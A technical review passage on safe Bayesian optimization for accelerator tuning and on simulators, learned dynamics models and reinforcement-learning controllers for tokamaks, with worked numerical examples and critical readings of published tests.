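Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true gᵢ(x) lies at or below uᵢ(x) for every signal and every setting at once. Then, with the same probability, every limit holds wherever all the upper bounds are at or below zero. The safe set contains those settings, less a margin τ:

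S = {x : maxᵢ uᵢ(x) ≤ −τ}.

The algorithm then applies its usual acquisition rule, but only to settings in S. It still favors settings where the objective is uncertain, but excludes those where a loss is uncertain.

Kirschner and colleagues scale each signal as (reading − limit) / limit, so −1 means no loss and 0 means the signal is at its limit. Before the model has any data, its upper bound on each signal is above zero everywhere, so every untested setting counts as unsafe. They recommend a margin of τ = 0.1, which keeps the upper bound at least 10% below the limit, because the model predicts the average reading and an interlock can respond to a single noisy one.

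They also set β to 1, so the bound is only one standard deviation above the prediction. A normal distribution has 16% of its probability beyond that point. With τ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a setting on the edge of the safe set has about a 0.1% chance of breaking that limit. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is about 7%. The protection therefore depends on how large the model's standard deviation is at that setting and on whether it is accurate.

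Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented SafeOpt, the first algorithm of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt needs one or more settings already known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the signal can change with the setting. For a loss limit, if the upper bound at a safe setting x is u(x), the loss at a distance d from x can be at most u(x) + L × d. A setting at that distance joins the safe set if this sum is at or below zero. With an upper bound of −0.5 at 2 amperes and L = 1 per ampere, every setting within half an ampere qualifies.

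SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of settings within the safe set. The first contains settings that might maximize the objective, because their upper bounds on it are at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. The second contains settings that might enlarge the safe set if a reading there turned out well. The algorithm tries the setting in either group with the most uncertain prediction, so it uses some trials on settings that are unlikely to be the best.

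SafeOpt also cannot cross a band of settings with high losses, so if the best setting lies beyond one, it finds only the best setting on the side where it started. In Sui and colleagues' version, the objective itself had to stay above a threshold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several constraints separate from the objective and tested it on a four-rotor drone. Accelerators need that extension because the settings that give the most beam may also lose too much of it.

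### When the lengthscale is too long

A lengthscale that is too long can make the model mark an unsafe setting as safe. Suppose the steering magnet from the earlier worked example now has a loss monitor. Trials at 1 A and 2 A give losses of 10% and 20% of the limit, so g = −0.9 and −0.8. The loss model has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.05, with √β = 2 and τ = 0.1.

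With a lengthscale of 3 A, the two trials have a correlation of 0.946, and the weights for their readings solve

1.0025 w₁ + 0.946 w₂ = −0.9

0.946 w₁ + 1.0025 w₂ = −0.8,

which gives w₁ = −1.32 and w₂ = 0.45. A setting of 3 A has covariances of 0.80 and 0.95 with the two trials, so the predicted loss there is 0.80 × (−1.32) + 0.95 × 0.45 = −0.63. The standard deviation is 0.175 and the upper bound −0.28, comfortably inside the safe set. The same arithmetic for other settings, and for a lengthscale of 1 A, gives these upper bounds:

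| Setting | Lengthscale 1 A | Lengthscale 3 A |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 A | −0.20 (safe) | −0.61 (safe) |
| 2.5 A | +0.22 | −0.54 (safe) |
| 3 A | +1.15 | −0.28 (safe) |
| 3.5 A | +1.69 | +0.02 |

Now suppose that the edge of the beam reaches a collimator a little above 2 A, so the true value is −0.4 at 2.5 A and +0.3 at 3 A. The model with the long lengthscale allows a trial at 3 A, and the beam trips. The true loss there is more than five standard deviations above the prediction. Even a more cautious setting of √β = 3 would have allowed the trial, because the upper bound would be −0.11, which is still within the limit.

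Most software fits the lengthscale to the readings, which makes this worse. The two readings are nearly equal, and their likelihood is about 2.5 times higher with a lengthscale of 3 A than with 1 A. Fitting to readings from a quiet region tends to produce a model that is too smooth beyond it. Kirschner and colleagues keep the lengthscale fixed during a run, at 0.2 of each setting's allowed range.

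A limit on step size gives some protection against a wrong model. Kirschner and colleagues call this limit η and set it to 10% of the range, which would be 0.5 A here. From 2 A, the magnet could then go no further than 2.5 A, where the reading would be −0.4 instead of the predicted −0.72. Adding that reading raises the upper bound at 3 A to about zero, which removes 3 A from the safe set. This works only if losses start to rise within one step of the limit. If the loss jumped from 20% to 130% of the limit between 2.9 and 3 A, neither lengthscale nor the step limit would reliably protect against this.

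Operators can also look for the mistake themselves. During a run, Kirschner and colleagues' software plots the predicted objective and losses along the line it is searching, with the safe stretch of the axis in green and the unsafe stretch in red. In a synthetic example with lengthscales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the green stretch for the longest lengthscale is too wide after the first reading, and a later trial inside it breaks the limit. An operator who knows that losses rise steeply in that direction could shorten the lengthscale or narrow the range before the trial. If a trial does break the limit, the predicted safe set may be empty, and Kirschner and colleagues advise going back to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter lengthscale. The plots help only if somebody watches them, and in a run with many magnets they show only one line at a time.

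### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes within a chosen distance ε of the best value it can safely reach. The proof has several conditions:

- The user supplies at least one setting that really is safe.
- The true function belongs to the class that the kernel describes, and the user knows an upper bound B on its squared norm, which measures how large and how rough the function is.
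- The user knows the Lipschitz constant L.
- The measurement noise averages to zero and has a known bound.
- The function stays the same throughout the run.

Accelerators often fail the last condition. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* reports that the best injection settings at SuperKEKB move unpredictably within a few hours, and that settings that once worked well often work less well when operators reuse them. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, beam loss during the Bayesian stage peaked at 5 to 6% above its starting value when the models used simulations or the past week's data, and at 13 to 23% above when they used one to three months of data. The team made only one run per model, but a safe set computed from the older data would have had the same weakness.

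The bound itself is also a problem. Sui and colleagues' proof uses

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ_t measures how much t readings can reveal about the function. At the tenth trial, with δ = 0.05 and γ_t as low as 1, the second term is about 44,600. The upper bound would then lie more than 200 standard deviations above the prediction, and the safe set would hardly ever grow.

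Fiedler and colleagues know of no SafeOpt implementation that used the theoretical value for the width of the confidence band. Programmers instead pick a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, typically 2, 3 or 4, and the safety proof no longer applies. To test the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. They gave the model the correct kernel and also the correct lengthscale, which would not be known for a real accelerator. With a multiple of 2, the true function left the confidence band somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, though the rate varied widely. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

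Newer formulas give much tighter bounds that a program can evaluate during a run, but they still need a limit on the function's norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers have no way to derive one from what they normally know about a machine, and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot at present be made reliably safe in practice. Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the Gaussian process to choose among safe settings but takes no part of the safety check from it. A setting at distance d from a tested one is safe if

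reading + E + L × d ≤ 0,

where E is the largest possible noise. In the magnet example, with E = 0.05 and L = 2 per ampere, the reading of −0.8 at 2 A would allow settings up to 2.375 A. An operator can at least discuss whether a loss could rise faster than that, which is hard to do for a norm. But near a collimator L may have to be very large, and the steps become correspondingly small. Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO on synthetic functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm and estimates it from data, deliberately on the high side, with a proof of safety for the resulting algorithm.

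### Searching along lines

SafeOpt checks a grid of candidate settings, which limits it to a few dimensions. Ten values for each of 16 magnets would make 10¹⁶ combinations. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) presents LineBO, which avoids the grid by searching along one line at a time. Each line passes through the best setting so far, and one model covers all the lines, so readings from earlier lines inform the search on later ones. SafeLineBO is the version that uses SafeOpt to search each line.

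The direction of the line matters. If it is random, then on average

E[(slope along the line)²] = (steepest slope)² / d

for d settings, so with 16 magnets a typical line captures only a quarter of the steepest slope. The 2022 version, A-LineBO, therefore estimates a good direction first:

1. It makes 2d trials within a distance η of the current best setting, all inside the safe set.
2. It finds the safe setting with the highest predicted objective among these neighbours. The line runs from the old best setting through the new one.
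3. It makes ten trials along that line, updates the best setting and starts again.

One round takes 20 trials with five magnets and 42 with sixteen. If the most promising setting lies outside the safe set, the algorithm may instead try the nearest safe setting, provided that a loss prediction there is more uncertain than the objective prediction. The reading may extend the safe set in a useful direction. In the A-LineBO-loc variant, the step limit η also applies along the line. C-LineBO changes one magnet at a time instead of estimating a direction.

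Because LineBO searches along straight lines, it can get stuck in a U-shaped safe region, where a line from one arm to the other leaves the region. SafeOpt would work its way round the bend. The LineBO paper expects the problem to matter little if losses are low near the optimum.

The first tests on SwissFEL, in 2019, adjusted as many as 40 settings to increase pulse energy. The loss monitors were unavailable, so the constraint was a minimum pulse energy. SafeLineBO stayed above this minimum, and in about 15 minutes and 600 steps it exceeded the energy that experts had reached earlier. The constraint protected the quality of the X-ray beam during the search, but the tests did not check whether the method could keep beam losses low.

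### The tests at HIPA

HIPA sends protons through two cyclotrons, machines in which the beam spirals outwards as it gains energy. In the 2022 tests, Kirschner and colleagues adjusted quadrupole magnets in the low-energy line ahead of the first cyclotron to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. The constraints were limits on 224 signals that could stop the beam, mostly loss-monitor readings and collimator currents and temperatures. Where a signal had a warning limit, the team used that limit instead of the trip limit, so a small violation would not necessarily stop the machine.

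The first test used five magnets and a beam of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current. The team detuned the magnets by hand so that every method started from the same poor settings. The second test used all 16 magnets in the line at production current, and the team left the machine near its normal settings because detuning it would have been dangerous. For comparison, they ran CMA-ES, A-LineBO without constraints, and Nelder–Mead, a classical search that moves a small cluster of trial settings towards better values.

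| Test | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 magnets, low current | Nelder–Mead | Beam trip at step 12, after milder violations at steps 2 to 4 |
| | A-LineBO without constraints | Beam trip at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | One violation without a trip; finished |
| | Safe LineBO variants | Finished without a trip |
| 16 magnets, production current | CMA-ES | Beam trip; run ended after 50 steps |
| | C-LineBO-loc | Beam trip; run ended after 110 steps |
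| | A-LineBO-loc | Finished twice without a trip |

In the low-current test, the safe methods and CMA-ES reached similar losses, and A-LineBO-loc did so fastest. Variants without a step limit took about one and a half times as long, because HIPA's feedback systems needed more time to settle after large changes. The models for 224 signals took about 1.5 seconds to compute per step, compared with 0.01 seconds for the version without constraints.

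C-LineBO-loc caused a trip even though it was supposed to be safe. The production-current test used an earlier configuration with no margin (τ = 0) and a single constraint on the highest of the 224 scaled signals. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this configuration made the confidence bounds wrong, or that noise pushed a signal over a limit it was already very close to.

An example with two signals shows why merging is risky. Suppose one changes as −0.2 − 0.3x and the other as −0.9 + 0.5x when a magnet moves by x amperes. Trials at x = 0 and 0.5 give merged readings of −0.2 and −0.35, so the loss appears to be falling. But the second signal has risen from −0.9 to −0.65 and will cross its limit at x = 1.8. A separate model of the second signal would have data on this rise. The merged signal doesn't show it until the second signal becomes the larger one, at about x = 0.9, where the curve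 has a kink that a smooth kernel fits poorly.

The paper recommends a margin, shorter lengthscales and separate constraints, but shows this more cautious configuration only at low current. A-LineBO-loc's two clean runs at production current used the same risky configuration as the run that tripped. Even if that configuration had a 30% chance of a trip per run, two runs in a row would be clean about half the time. The low-current test is also weak evidence, because CMA-ES completed it without a trip despite having no constraints.

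When HIPA's protection system trips, it stops the beam before the software records the measurement, so nobody knows how far the limit was exceeded. Unless the software adds an artificial bad reading, the model has no data at the settings that caused the trip.

### The test at SwissFEL

In another SwissFEL experiment from the same paper, the team tuned the target positions at which the feedback system was meant to hold the electron beam in the undulators. The text gives the number of settings as 10 and the figure caption gives it as 24, and nothing else in the paper shows which is correct. The team again combined the loss signals, 16 this time, into a single constraint.

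A-LineBO, A-LineBO-loc and CMA-ES all ended at a similar pulse energy. A-LineBO took large steps that often made the energy drop, while A-LineBO-loc, which limits the step size, kept it steadier. Kirschner and colleagues prefer A-LineBO-loc because it would disturb an experiment less if tuning went on at the same time. The team observed no losses during the test, so the constraint never took effect.

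### What followed, and whether operators use it

The Paul Scherrer Institut built these methods into a program for its operators. In a January 2022 talk, *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation*, Snuverink (2022) describes its use at SwissFEL, at HIPA and on a muon beamline. The program checks the beam limits before it moves to the next step, and the operator can pause it or return the machine to any earlier step. Snuverink calls the tool ready to use but lists a tricky installation and heavy computing demands, and notes that "Operator is still needed". A December 2021 test on the muon beamline tuned 20 magnets without constraints. Further tests and a systematic comparison of algorithms were still to come, so the talk describes a working tool in trials rather than one that operators relied on every day.

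Later work with an explicit safety method has tuned equipment further from the beam. The European XFEL distributes a timing signal over 3.4 kilometres of laser links, so that experiments can synchronise a laser with the X-ray pulses. *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of safe Bayesian optimization to tune that system's feedback controllers. The researchers tested the method in a simulation of the system and on a laboratory setup. A bad trial on the synchronization system would spoil the timing rather than steer a high-power beam into a wall.

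*Two-stage constrained Bayesian optimization for particle accelerator tuning* (Ji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for SLAC's MeV-UED facility, which uses short electron pulses to study fast changes in materials. A measurement there is useless if the beam misses a collimator opening or a screen. The algorithm first explores to learn which settings give valid measurements, then searches those settings for good combinations of beam properties. The poster abstract reports a dramatic improvement in the share of valid data but gives no figures. The method is constrained rather than safe because it gives no guarantee about individual trials. The facility doesn't need one, since a missed screen mainly wastes time.

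Safe-set methods do not appear to be in routine use on accelerators. The more recent tests on working machines rely on simpler limits. *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction*, from TRIUMF, proposes two versions of Bayesian optimization that don't need a model of beam losses. One caps the steering angles, and the other lowers a setting's score as the steering moves away from neutral.

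SuperKEKB's injection tool takes this approach furthest. Kato and Mitsuka tested it in November and December 2024 while the collider was taking data. The tool varies three settings inside a small box around their current values. Experienced operators chose the size of the box from what they knew to be harmless. After 40 trials, the tool moves the box to the best settings found, within an overall range that operators consider safe, and searches again. It also breaks every change into steps of at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians.

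Injection efficiency improved by more than its normal fluctuation in 2 of 4 sessions on the electron ring and 4 of 8 on the positron ring. In one session it rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which helped the collider reach a record beam current. No trial in the 12 sessions caused a beam abort. That result alone rules out, at 95% confidence, only an abort rate above about 22% per session, but the staff evidently trusted the box of allowed settings enough to try it while the collider was running for physics. The method cannot detect when drift has made a setting inside the box dangerous, and Kato and Mitsuka leave drift to future work.

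The LANSCE tests of 2026 used even smaller steps, at most 0.05 degrees in the phase of a cavity field and 0.02% in its amplitude, within a narrow overall range. After 50 trials the software switched from Bayesian optimization to extremum seeking, which makes each setting oscillate slightly at its own frequency so that the settings drift towards lower loss. Losses at the end of the linear accelerator fell by about 25%, while the beam current generally stayed within about 2% of its starting value. The LANSCE paper says that real use would need more attention to safety, and suggests adding explicit constraints to both stages.

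## Building the simulators and surrogate models that controllers learn from

Bayesian optimization can run on a working machine because it usually needs no more than a few hundred trials, but reinforcement learning needs far more. *Cheetah* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that needed six million trials to learn to steer and focus the beam at ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg. Each trial on the real machine takes 10 to 20 seconds, because the magnets have to settle and a camera has to record the beam, so training there would have taken about three years of continuous beam time. Training on a tokamak would also be dangerous, since an untrained policy picks its commands more or less at random and any of them could end in a disruption.

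Researchers usually train the policy in a computer model and then move it to the machine. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, lists a fast simulator and a frequently repeated task among the conditions that favour reinforcement learning over methods such as Bayesian optimization, because one training run then serves many tuning sessions. But the policy also adapts to the model's errors.

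### Physics simulators

A physics simulator calculates the machine's response from equations. Cheetah, the simulator behind the ARES policy, describes each particle by its position, its direction and its energy offset, and multiplies these numbers by a matrix R for every magnet or empty stretch it passes. In an empty stretch of length L, for example, a particle at position x with slope x′ moves to x + Lx′ and keeps its slope. A faster mode tracks only the beam's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

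μ_out = R μ_in

Σ_out = R Σ_in Rᵀ.

Cheetah also multiplies the matrices of neighbouring elements together, so a single matrix can represent a long row of magnets. On a laptop, its fastest configuration took 0.02 milliseconds per step for a two-metre section of ARES. Ocelot, an established code, took 182 milliseconds, and ASTRA took 264 seconds when it included space charge, the repulsion between the beam's particles. The six million steps used in training would take more than 12 days in Ocelot. Kaiser and colleagues put the whole training at just over an hour with Cheetah, including 27 minutes to generate those steps.

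Cheetah is fast because by default it ignores space charge, other effects of the particles on one another, and the finer nonlinear effects of the magnets. It also needs inputs that nobody can measure fully, such as the properties of the incoming beam and the small misalignments of the magnets. Kaiser and colleagues tried to infer the misalignments from measurements left over from other experiments. Their method found the correct values with simulated data and plausible values with real ARES data, but they had no independent measurement to check the ARES values against.

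Tokamak simulators tend to model only one part of the problem. NSFsim, from the company Next Step Fusion, calculates the plasma's magnetic equilibrium from the coil currents, which gives the plasma's shape and position. A magnet controller on DIII-D was trained in it. Such calculations are much slower than Cheetah's matrix calculations. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model...*, note that training a policy on FGE, another magnetic simulator, can take hours.

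TORAX simulates the plasma's interior by solving four coupled equations, for ion heat, electron heat, particles and electric current, from the centre outwards. Its inputs include the magnetic geometry, the heating and a model of how turbulence carries heat. Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024), in *TORAX*, report fast run times and agreement with an older code, RAPTOR, though both codes could still differ from a real plasma. According to *TokaGrad* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, TORAX's run time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the simulated discharge. TORAX also lacks TokaGrad's treatment of the jump into high-confinement mode and of the pedestal, the steep rise in pressure that then forms at the plasma's edge.

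### Surrogates of simulators

When a simulator is too slow, engineers can run it many times in advance and train a neural network on its inputs and outputs. One such network, QLKNN, replaces the turbulent transport code QuaLiKiz and can run inside TORAX. EFITNN imitates EFIT, the standard code for working out a plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. It computes the shape from 68 signals with a relative error below 1%. This takes 0.08 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every millisecond.

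A surrogate leaves out whatever its simulator leaves out and adds errors of its own, which tend to grow outside the range of its training examples. Kaiser and colleagues point out that a network trained to map all the actuators directly to all the sensors is hard to reuse for another task. They suggest using a smaller network inside an ordinary simulator to model the physics the simulator lacks, such as space charge. Even a surrogate of one specific machine may not help its controller. A surrogate of Injector 2, a proton cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute, helped the controller in one configuration and hurt it in another.

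### Models learned from archived shots

Researchers can also train a dynamics model directly on recordings of the machine, without a simulator. This approach appeals to tokamak researchers because physics codes still predict some quantities poorly, including how the temperature and rotation profiles evolve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on about 18,000 DIII-D shots, each with about four seconds of data at 20-millisecond intervals. From the plasma's state and the actuator settings, the model predicts a normal distribution for the state 20 milliseconds later.

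The archive covers more than a decade, during which DIII-D changed its hardware several times, so the same commands may not produce the same plasma today. The model also omits actuator delays. Physicists reconstruct the archived profiles as smooth curves after the shot, while the plasma control system has to use noisier live estimates. The team tried to train a model on the live estimates, but they were too noisy. On DIII-D, the policy responded to changes of target but kept a steady offset that was largely absent in simulation. The team attributes this mainly to the difference between the archived and live profiles.

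In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with a converter, a network that makes smooth archived profiles resemble noisy live ones. The policy trains on the converted profiles, while the dynamics model still uses the smooth ones. In simulated tests with converted profiles, training with the converter improved the rotation score from −1,032 to −405, where zero is perfect. This comparison favours the policy trained with the converter, because the same converter produced the test profiles. In one DIII-D shot for each task, the typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for electron temperature. The team had no machine time to test a policy trained without the converter, so the converter's effect on DIII-D performance is unknown.

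### How small errors grow

To simulate a whole shot, a learned model has to use each prediction as the input for the next one, and its errors build up. Suppose a model of the plasma's vertical position predicts 0.1 millimetres too high at every 1-millisecond step, and the plasma's own dynamics multiply any existing error by a at each step. After n steps the error is

eₙ = 0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) millimetres.

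| Steps | a = 0.98 (errors fade) | a = 1 (errors persist) | a = 1.02 (errors grow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 10 | 0.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 100 | 4.3 mm | 10 mm | 31 mm |
| 400 | 5.0 mm | 40 mm | 13,800 mm |

All three cases would get the same excellent score in a single-step test. An elongated plasma without feedback behaves like the case in the last column, where the error exceeds 65 centimetres, the minor radius of the HL-3 tokamak, after about 250 steps. From then on, a policy would be training on a plasma that could not exist. Random errors are less harmful because they partly cancel. With a = 1, independent errors of 0.1 millimetres would add up to only about 2 millimetres after 400 steps.

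Wu and colleagues reduce the problem with scheduled sampling. At the start of training, their model receives the recorded state at every step. Over 300 passes through the data, they gradually replace the recorded states with the model's own predictions, so it learns to continue from slightly wrong inputs. Another remedy is to start each simulation from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, but the policy then gets less practice with the delayed effects of its commands.

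### What a score on archived shots leaves out

Engineers usually test a learned model on shots they kept out of its training. Those shots come from the same operators, with the same habits. Suppose a plasma's energy rises by 2 units for each unit of extra heating and falls by 1 for each unit of extra gas, and operators have always raised the two together. Every shot in the archive then shows a gain of 1. These three models all fit the archive perfectly, including any shots held back for testing:

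| Model of the energy change | Prediction for one unit of heating alone |
|---|---|
| heating | 1 |
| 3 × heating − 2 × gas | 3 |
| 0.5 × heating + 0.5 × gas | 0.5 |

During training, a policy tries combinations of settings that operators never used. It gets a high reward wherever the model predicts better results than the real machine would produce, so training tends to push the policy toward the model's errors.

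Wu and colleagues measured something similar on HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, China. They trained a model on shots with plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and tested it on shots at 700. In the example they show, the predicted current was off by 152.6 kiloamperes and never reached the real maximum. Adding two to four shots at the higher current to the training data cut the average error by 90%, and with six the model did almost as well as with all 67 available. Predictions of the plasma's shape degraded less when the training data had no shots at 700 kiloamperes. A model may therefore need only a few extra shots to cover a new operating range, but another controller has to run those shots first.

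### Randomization, ensembles and penalties

Domain randomization varies the uncertain parts of a simulator during training, so the policy learns to work on many possible machines. For ARES, each training episode used randomly drawn misalignments and a random incoming beam, so the policy had to respond to the measured beam rather than memorise one set of magnet currents. It then worked on the real accelerator without further training. The DIII-D rotation team added random noise to the policy's inputs and increased the noise until performance in simulation began to decline.

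Randomization covers only what the engineer chooses to vary. Training with random misalignments doesn't prepare a policy for space charge if the simulator omits it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) presents this limit as an advantage, because engineers can use the range of plasma states covered in training to judge where the controller should work.

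An ensemble is a group of models trained on different random samples of the same archive. The DIII-D team used 25 and picked one at random for each simulated shot, so a policy that exploited a quirk of one model would do badly in the others. The spread between the models' predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. In the heating example, if the training method favours small coefficients, every model will fit 0.5 and 0.5, and the ensemble will predict 0.5 instead of 2, with little spread.

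An uncertainty penalty discourages the policy from going where the models disagree. In its simplest form, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s becomes

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is the ensemble's uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is too small the policy exploits the model's errors, and if it is too large the policy hardly departs from what operators already did.

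The evidence on these penalties is mixed. In the simulated rotation tests by Sonker and colleagues, plain PPO, a standard training algorithm with no penalty, had the lowest error, 29.5. MOPO, which uses the penalty above, had an error of 84.6, worse than a policy that just imitated the operators (36.5). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) tested four similar tasks, and MOPO beat PPO on all of them. MOBILE, another penalty method, came close to PPO in the earlier test but ranked last of twelve methods on rotation in the later one. Bao and colleagues tuned MOPO's λ separately for each task and chose values from 0.5 to 5, so the ranking probably depends a good deal on tuning.

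### The HL-3 model and its test on the device

Wu and colleagues trained the dynamics model for HL-3 on 832 successful discharges from between 2022 and 2024, so it had few examples of how a plasma is lost. At each step, the model takes the last 30 milliseconds of 44 signals and predicts 25 quantities one millisecond ahead: the plasma current, six measures of shape and position, and 18 coil currents. Scheduled sampling and other refinements cut its error by at least 58.8% compared with a standard recurrent network.

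Their policy sets the voltages of 17 coils a thousand times a second. It trained in 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, over about 500 simulated episodes of half a second each. ITER's shortest planned interval between pulses is 30 minutes, so a team could in principle retrain a policy of this size between pulses. In simulation, the policy kept the plasma current within 0.85% of its target. On the device, it received the plasma's shape from EFITNN, and the software limited how fast each voltage could change to 20 volts per millisecond.

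| Campaign | Shots under the policy's control | Longest period | After the return to PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 100 ms | Frequent disruptions |
| Second | 3 | 400 ms | No disruptions |

The same policy ran in both campaigns, so retraining cannot explain the improvement. HL-3's fast vertical control system was under development during the first campaign and had matured by the second. The team had also lengthened the gradual changeover between controllers from 10 to 30 milliseconds. Either change could have contributed to the improvement, as could chance, because each campaign had only three shots.

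The usual PID controller on HL-3 regulates only the plasma's current and position. The learned policy also controlled four measures of the plasma's shape, and Wu and colleagues report that it tracked them well. The plasma's position stayed steadily offset from its target, though they consider the precision similar to PID's. In one shot, they lowered the targets for triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, by 0.2 from the values used in training. After about 90 milliseconds, the upper triangularity was 0.131 against a target of 0.128, and the lower was 0.423 against a target of 0.396.

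Errors in the dynamics model do less harm on the device than in a long simulation, because the policy gets a fresh measurement every millisecond and can correct for them. When the team froze the voltages for 30 milliseconds at the end of one period of control, the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate, which showed how much this feedback matters.

### One policy, three simulated plasmas

A policy trained in a physics simulator can fail if the real plasma loses heat differently from the simulated one. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested for this failure by changing the simulator after training. Their policy adjusts the plasma current, beam heating and elongation of an ITER-sized plasma in the TORAX simulator to keep the stored thermal energy and the edge safety factor at their targets. The edge safety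 factor describes how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma and serves as a measure of stability.

In the simulator it trained on, the policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. In 12 of the 15 failures, the heating ended at its maximum of 100 megawatts, so some of those targets may have been impossible for any controller to reach.

The team then replaced the turbulent transport model with two others, one of them QLKNN. They also changed the density, the pedestal and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs, which rose from 40% to 85% in one case and 100% in the other. These changes went far beyond the randomization in training, which varied the applied beam power by less than 4%. The root-mean-square error across both quantities was 3.17% in the original simulator, and 5.30% and 4.25% in the changed ones, but these figures are only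 roughly comparable because the three tests used different sets of targets. Choi and colleagues report the share of targets met, 85%, only for the original simulator. With an error of around 5%, a fair number of cases in the changed simulators could lie outside the 5% tolerance.

In another test, the team added a constant error to the energy measurement halfway through a run. The target was 270 megajoules:

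| Error added to the measurement | Final measured energy | Final true energy |
|---|---|---|
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ |
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ |

The policy brought the measured value back to the target but left the true energy about 17 to 18% off. Choi and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the policy uses feedback instead of replaying memorised commands. But using feedback does not protect against a faulty sensor. Any controller that relies on a single measurement would make the same error, and on a real machine an energy reading that is too low would cause it to overheat the plasma.

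The whole study took place in simulation and used a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with another run. The simulator leaves out the response times of the actuators and the lower-level controllers that would carry out the commands, and it adds no random noise to the measured energy or safety factor. Changing the transport model does not test how any of these limitations affect the results.

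### Testing controllers inside a learned simulator

Bao and colleagues built RL4F, a public benchmark for comparing training methods on the same tasks. They trained an ensemble of 25 dynamics models on about 18,000 historical DIII-D discharges, then replayed the operators' recorded commands through the ensemble and saved the plasma behaviour it predicted. After filtering, they had 5,882 artificial shots that combine real commands with simulated plasmas. Each method trains a controller on these shots, and the benchmark tests the controller on the same ensemble.

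The benchmark has four tasks, in which the controller must track the profile of rotation, density, temperature or pressure. Bao and colleagues tested twelve methods on 300 held-out shots, with ten random seeds per shot. No method was best on all four tasks. RAMBO, which trains its policy against deliberately pessimistic models, had the lowest error on rotation but the highest on temperature.

These scores show which method copes best with this simulator, but not how well a controller would work on DIII-D, because the model that produced the training data is also used to evaluate the controllers. Its accuracy on real shots is modest. For the largest component of the rotation profile, it explains 45% of the variance in held-out DIII-D data. A second model, trained on the artificial shots, explains 91% of the variance in held-out artificial data. The artificial plasma is evidently much easier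 to predict than the real one, which probably makes it easier to control too. The small error bars reflect only how repeatable the simulations are. Bao and colleagues warn that the benchmark does not replace tests on a real device.

Testing policies in a different type of model from the one they were trained on is a partial check. Sonker and colleagues trained DIII-D profile controllers on recurrent networks, then tested them on both those networks and a transformer. For rotation, a policy with its own memory scored better than a simple one in the recurrent networks (−362 against −383) but clearly worse in the transformer (−441 against −372), so a ranking from one simulator may not hold even in another simulator of the same machine. The policy that also received a summary of the plasma's recent behaviour came first in both. However, both kinds of model learned from DIII-D's archive, so the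 check would miss any error caused by the archive lacking conditions that operators there never tried.

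## Training a reinforcement learning agent to tune an accelerator

Bayesian optimization starts a new search each time the machine needs retuning. Reinforcement learning does most of its searching beforehand, during training, and the resulting policy can often retune the machine in a few steps. Training on the machine itself avoids a simulator's errors, but the poor settings the policy tries early in training are applied to a real beam.

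### Rewards, and what they can go wrong on

At each step t, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation sₜ, such as a set of beam positions and losses. It chooses an action aₜ, such as a change in some magnet currents, and then receives a reward rₜ and the next observation. One tuning attempt is an episode, which ends when the beam meets its target or the allowed steps run out. The agent learns to maximize the expected return, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

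Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its weight, so the agent can learn to accept a worse beam for a step or two if a better one follows.

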